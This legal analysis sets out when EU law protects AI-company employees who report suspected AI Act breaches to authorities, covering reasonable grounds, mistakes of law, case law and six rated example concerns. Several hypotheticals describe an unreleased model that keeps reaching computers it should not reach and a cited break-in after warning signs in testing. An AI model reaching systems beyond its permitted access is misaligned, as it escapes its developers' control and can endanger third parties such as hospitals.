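Article 6(1)(a) of the consolidated Directive requires a reporting person to have had "reasonable grounds to believe" that her information on breaches was true at the time of reporting and fell within the Directive's scope. Article 5(2) defines such information to include "reasonable suspicions" and potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". As Koivula and Koch tell potential whistleblowers, protection does not depend on whether an investigation later confirms a violation. The breach does not have to be serious either. Under Article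 11(3), Member States may let an authority close a case because the breach is clearly minor, but the person who reported it keeps her protection.

### How much evidence she needs

Under Recital 32 of the Directive, the test depends on the circumstances and the information available to the person at the time of reporting. People who knowingly report false or misleading information get no protection, but those who make an honest mistake are still protected. Recital 43 also protects people who have no positive evidence but raise reasonable concerns or suspicions. It excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay" and information that is already fully public.

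The researcher who saw a blank on the release checklist where the biological evaluation should be has good grounds for a report. A colleague in sales who heard over lunch that "safety skipped the bio tests" has a rumour. If she then asks one of the testers and he shows her a written instruction to skip them, her information is still second-hand, but she can substantiate it. That should be enough, because the most natural reading of the recital is that it excludes only unsubstantiated hearsay.

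An employee needs facts about her own employer's model, not just a sincere belief that every large model breaks the law. It is less clear how hard she must look for contrary facts. If results she thought were missing were in a folder she opened every day, the company could argue that the information was available to her. But the Directive does not require her to investigate, and searching systems she doesn't normally use could reveal what she is planning. A fair judge would probably expect her to check what she ordinarily sees in her job.

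Her motives are irrelevant under Recital 32, so it should not matter that the company recently passed her over for promotion. However, the European Commission found in its 2024 report that a few Member States appear to take motives into account, and that several wrongly add conditions, such as good faith, for exempting a whistleblower from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

According to the law journal eucrim, that exemption covers only disclosures that the engineer reasonably thought necessary to reveal a breach. She could easily justify sending the AI Office her test results and the release plan, but would struggle to justify sending her team's entire shared drive.

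### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

Suppose an outside laboratory did run the biological evaluation, but the results are in a folder that the researcher cannot open. She is mistaken about the facts, but the Directive clearly protects her because a blank on the checklist gave her reasonable grounds to believe the evaluation had not been done. She would lose protection if she had received the results by email and read them before she reported.

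A harder case is a mistake of law, where the facts in the report are accurate but a court later holds that the company did nothing unlawful. The court might find that the AI Act does not cover the model, or that the company did enough to comply.

The Directive's text gives good support for protecting an employee who was wrong about whether the AI Act covers the model. Article 6(1)(a) protects a reasonable belief that information falls within the Directive's scope, which is a legal question, so the legislators must have expected some people to get the law wrong. Since a company cannot infringe the AI Act with a model that the Act doesn't cover, a belief that the Act covers the model is also a belief about the Directive's scope. The company could object that "scope" means only the areas of law listed in Article 2 of the Directive, but this objection is weak because an employee often cannot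 tell whether her report belongs in one of those areas without knowing what the laws in that area cover.

The engineer has less support in the text if she was wrong about what the duty requires. Suppose she reports that the filters stop four requests in five, and a court decides that this was sufficient mitigation. The Act covered the model and everything she wrote was true, but a strict judge could say that her information was about lawful conduct and so was not information on a breach.

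Recital 43 contains the insider's best answer to the strict reading. It calls for protection of people who report "acts or omissions which the reporting person has reasonable grounds to consider as breaches". Considering something a breach involves a judgement about the law as well as the facts. Although it is only a recital, it can guide how a judge interprets "reasonable suspicions" and "potential breaches" in Article 5(2). The strict reading would also require an engineer to predict a judgment that experienced lawyers could not. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) similarly advises insiders that they need only reasonable grounds to believe that what they report may have been a violation.

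An insider who makes a reasonable mistake about what Article 55 requires therefore probably keeps her protection, though this is less certain than for a mistake of fact. She must still believe that the company broke a rule. Danger alone is not a breach, and a researcher who thinks a threshold is dangerous but accepts that the company was free to choose it has made no mistake of law.

### When lawyers and the Commission disagree

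Suppose the employee in Dublin reports that an unreleased model keeps reaching computers it should not be able to reach, and a court later rejects the Commission's lifecycle view and agrees with Barry Scannell, the lawyer who says the Act does not apply to testing.

The Directive covers reasonable suspicions and requires grounds, not certainty, so the engineer could reasonably believe that the Act applied even if she knew the law was unsettled. The company could argue that this doubt meant she could only have hoped that it applied. But she shared the published view of the authority that enforces the Act, and it would be odd to call her unreasonable for that. Legal doubt makes her view less likely to be correct, but it also means that more than one view is reasonable.

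The rules on references to the Court of Justice also support the insider. A national court of last instance must normally refer an open question of Union law unless the answer leaves no room for reasonable doubt. If such a court asked whether Article 55 covers a model in testing, it would accept that a reasonable lawyer could answer either way. The court could then hardly hold that an engineer was unreasonable to choose one of those answers.

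This argument works only if the law is really in doubt. It would be unreasonable to believe that a small spam filter poses a systemic risk, even though the law on general-purpose models is new. The argument also has less support when a company uses a model only internally, and Koivula and Koch call it unclear whether risks arising solely from internal deployment qualify. The date of the report also matters. If the Court of Justice ruled next year that the Act excludes all testing, the Dublin employee would keep her protection for a report she made today, but a colleague who made the same report after the ruling would have a much weaker case.

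What counts as reasonable probably also depends on the person reporting, since Recital 32 refers to her circumstances. A judge could expect more legal knowledge from the company's lawyer than from an engineer. If the compliance department has told the engineer that the Act does not apply, she should take its reasons seriously, because they are now part of the information available to her. An assurance without reasons, from a company that wants to avoid a report, should carry little weight. A memo showing that the model is far below the compute threshold and matches none of the most advanced models' capabilities could make her belief unreasonable.

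An insider can strengthen her grounds by asking someone independent first. Koivula and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service of the AI Whistleblower Initiative that lets insiders question a panel of experts anonymously without disclosing confidential information. A dated reply that her concern looks like a violation would be useful evidence in court, but a contrary reply would count against her and would be worth reading carefully before she reports.

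### What courts have decided

No court appears to have applied the test to a report about AI, and the Court of Justice has not yet explained what "reasonable grounds" means in the Directive. According to Abazi, Kafteranis and Kierans in *Handbook on Whistleblowing Jurisprudence*, a national court asked it to do so in *Himov*, but the Court indicated that the request was manifestly inadmissible because the national court had supplied too little information.

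Germany's Federal Labour Court did not need to decide the question in *2 AZR 51/25* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2025). In September 2023, a pharmaceutical sales representative saw his manager sign a tablet in place of a pharmacist. That evening, the manager asked the personnel department to start dismissing the representative, who reported the signature three days later. The employer argued that the false signature was not the kind of violation that German law covers. The court assumed that it was, but held that the dismissal was lawful because the employer had proved that it was not a reaction to the report.

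Under the court's findings, an AI insider in Germany is not protected merely because she knows about a breach, even if her employer dismisses her to stop her from reporting it, so waiting for better evidence is risky. She must also prove every condition for protection except the link between her report and the retaliation. She would presumably have to prove the facts that made her belief reasonable, so she should keep a dated note of what she saw.

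To obtain this second finding, she may have to prove more than Article 21(5) of the Directive requires, which is only that she reported and suffered a detriment. The Commission's 2024 report criticised national laws that require whistleblowers to prove "the legality of the reporting". A judge could answer that someone who had no reasonable grounds never made a protected report.

A reasonable belief does not protect an insider who tells the wrong person. In May 2026, an appeal court in Lower Saxony dismissed the claims of two senior managers at a carmaker, reportedly Volkswagen. According to Heuking's *LAG Lower Saxony Dismisses Damages Claims of Two Whistleblowers* (2026), one reason was that they had informed their superiors as part of their jobs instead of using the internal reporting channel. They had also done so before the German statute took effect, and the judgment is not final. The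 ruling should still worry safety researchers, who routinely send alarming results to their managers. A researcher who wants protection should also report her concern through the formal channel.

Irish law is more generous in one respect, because it covers dangers to the health or safety "of any individual" and the worker need not show that the employer broke a legal obligation. The Dublin employee might be able to rely on it if the model could reach a hospital's systems. In *Baranya*, a butcher at a meat factory lost his job soon after complaining that his work was causing him pain. Abazi and her co-authors explain that the Irish Supreme Court accepted in 2021 that such a complaint could qualify for protection. The court sent the case back partly because the lower court had not established exactly what the butcher had said, which is a good reason to report in writing.

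The European Convention on Human Rights may still protect an insider whose report turns out not to describe a breach. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a PwC employee who had leaked the tax arrangements of multinational companies, largely because the public had a strong interest in them. But Abazi and colleagues point out that the court weighs several factors in each case, including the whistleblower's good faith and the damage to the employer. The Directive does not require an insider to show that the public interest outweighed that damage, so its protection is more predictable.

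### Likely breaches and unlikely catastrophes

Article 5(2) applies the words "very likely to occur" to the breach, not to the harm. Suppose a researcher estimates that each year there is a one in a thousand chance that her company's model will help someone black out several countries. The breach here is the failure to mitigate that risk. If the company has approved a release on 1 March with no safeguard against such attacks, a breach is very likely, however unlikely the blackout is.

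The probability of harm does matter to whether Article 55 requires the company to do anything. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of an enormous blackout can call for mitigation even though the same chance of a bad restaurant recommendation does not.

In some cases the breach depends on an unlikely event. For example, a company can fail to report a serious incident only after one has happened. If an incident is improbable, an employee cannot say that this breach is very likely, even if she is sure that her managers would hide an incident. But if the company has no system for tracking incidents, she could report that, because the failure already exists.

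"Very likely to occur" is better read as concerning what the company will do, with doubt about the law falling under the separate test of reasonable grounds. Otherwise an employer might argue that the two probabilities should be multiplied. If an insider is 90% sure that the company will release the model unchanged, and thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would find this unlawful, the chance of a breach is 54%, which is hardly "very likely". On that reading, potential breaches would be reportable only where the law was already clear.

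The danger itself matters more if the researcher wants to go straight to the press on the grounds that the public is in imminent danger. A yearly risk of one in a thousand may be hard to describe as imminent danger, so she would be safer reporting to an authority.

### Six concerns

The ratings below are estimates because no court has ruled on such a case. They are for a case in which the insider works under EU law, uses a proper channel and is protected by a national statute that follows the Directive. The model has systemic-risk capabilities and, except in the last two rows, is already subject to Article 55 or will be on a planned release date.

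| Concern | Rule engaged | Strongest objection | How firmly she can expect protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ran no evaluation for a serious risk | Article 55(1)(a) and (b): evaluate the model and assess systemic risks | Someone else ran it, or the company had good reason to rely on an earlier one | **Very firmly.** The duty is clear, and if an evaluation exists after all, she has made an honest mistake of fact. |
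| The model passed a threshold in the company's framework, and the company ignored it | Article 55(1)(b): mitigate systemic risks, with the framework as evidence | The framework is not law, and the company may have reduced the risk another way | **Firmly.** The company itself had defined the risk as unacceptable, so she has good grounds to consider the release a breach. |
| The company's threshold seems too lax | Article 55(1)(b), if the threshold is below what any competent provider would accept | The Act sets no level, and the company gave reasons for its choice | **Weakly.** She may have good grounds to think the choice dangerous, but few to think it unlawful. |
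| The company secures the model's weights poorly | Article 55(1)(d): ensure adequate cybersecurity | Adequacy is a matter of degree, and no system is perfectly secure | **Firmly**, if she can identify a specific weakness. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a safe report. |
| A model used only in-house shows dangerous behaviour | Article 55(1)(b), if the Act covers the model | The company never placed the model on the market | **Doubtful.** A reasonable mistake about scope should not cost her protection, but she has limited support for her view of the law. |
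| The company noted warning signs in a test and continued | Article 55(1)(b), for risks that stem from development | The Act excludes testing before release, and tests exist to find such behaviour | **Fairly firmly** if the company plans to release the model, otherwise doubtful. The Commission's lifecycle view supports her, but no court has confirmed it. |

The engineer whose filters often fail can expect fairly firm protection if her employer set a limit on how often they may fail and is ignoring it. If the company considered her results and explained why it would release the model anyway, her protection is less firm, closer to that of the researcher who objects to a lax threshold.

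An employee worried that the model's weights are poorly secured should be careful how she gathers evidence. According to eucrim, the Directive exempts whistleblowers from liability for obtaining information unless they committed a self-standing criminal offence to get it. If she copied the weights to her own laptop to show it was possible, she would give her employer a strong case against her and might commit a crime. She could instead list the accounts that have access to the weights and the date she warned the security team.

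For the in-house model, the employee also needs to say what the company failed to do about the behaviour and why she thinks the Act applies.

Continuing a test after a warning sign can be responsible if the company first repairs the barrier and watches the model more closely. The case for a breach is stronger if nobody assessed what the model might do next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses a break-in that followed warning signs. Even in such a case, a report should rest on what the company knew and did at the time, not on how the test turned out.

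The researcher with the lax threshold can still approach the AI Office. AIWI quotes the Office's invitation to report possible violations of the Act or "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". She could argue that this invitation gave her reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered her report. The argument has some force for a person without legal training, but the invitation lists other dangerous activities separately from violations. She may prefer to report anonymously, but under Article 6(3), an anonymous whistleblower whom the company later identifies is protected only if she meets the same conditions as everyone else. She therefore cannot count on the Directive if the company identifies her.
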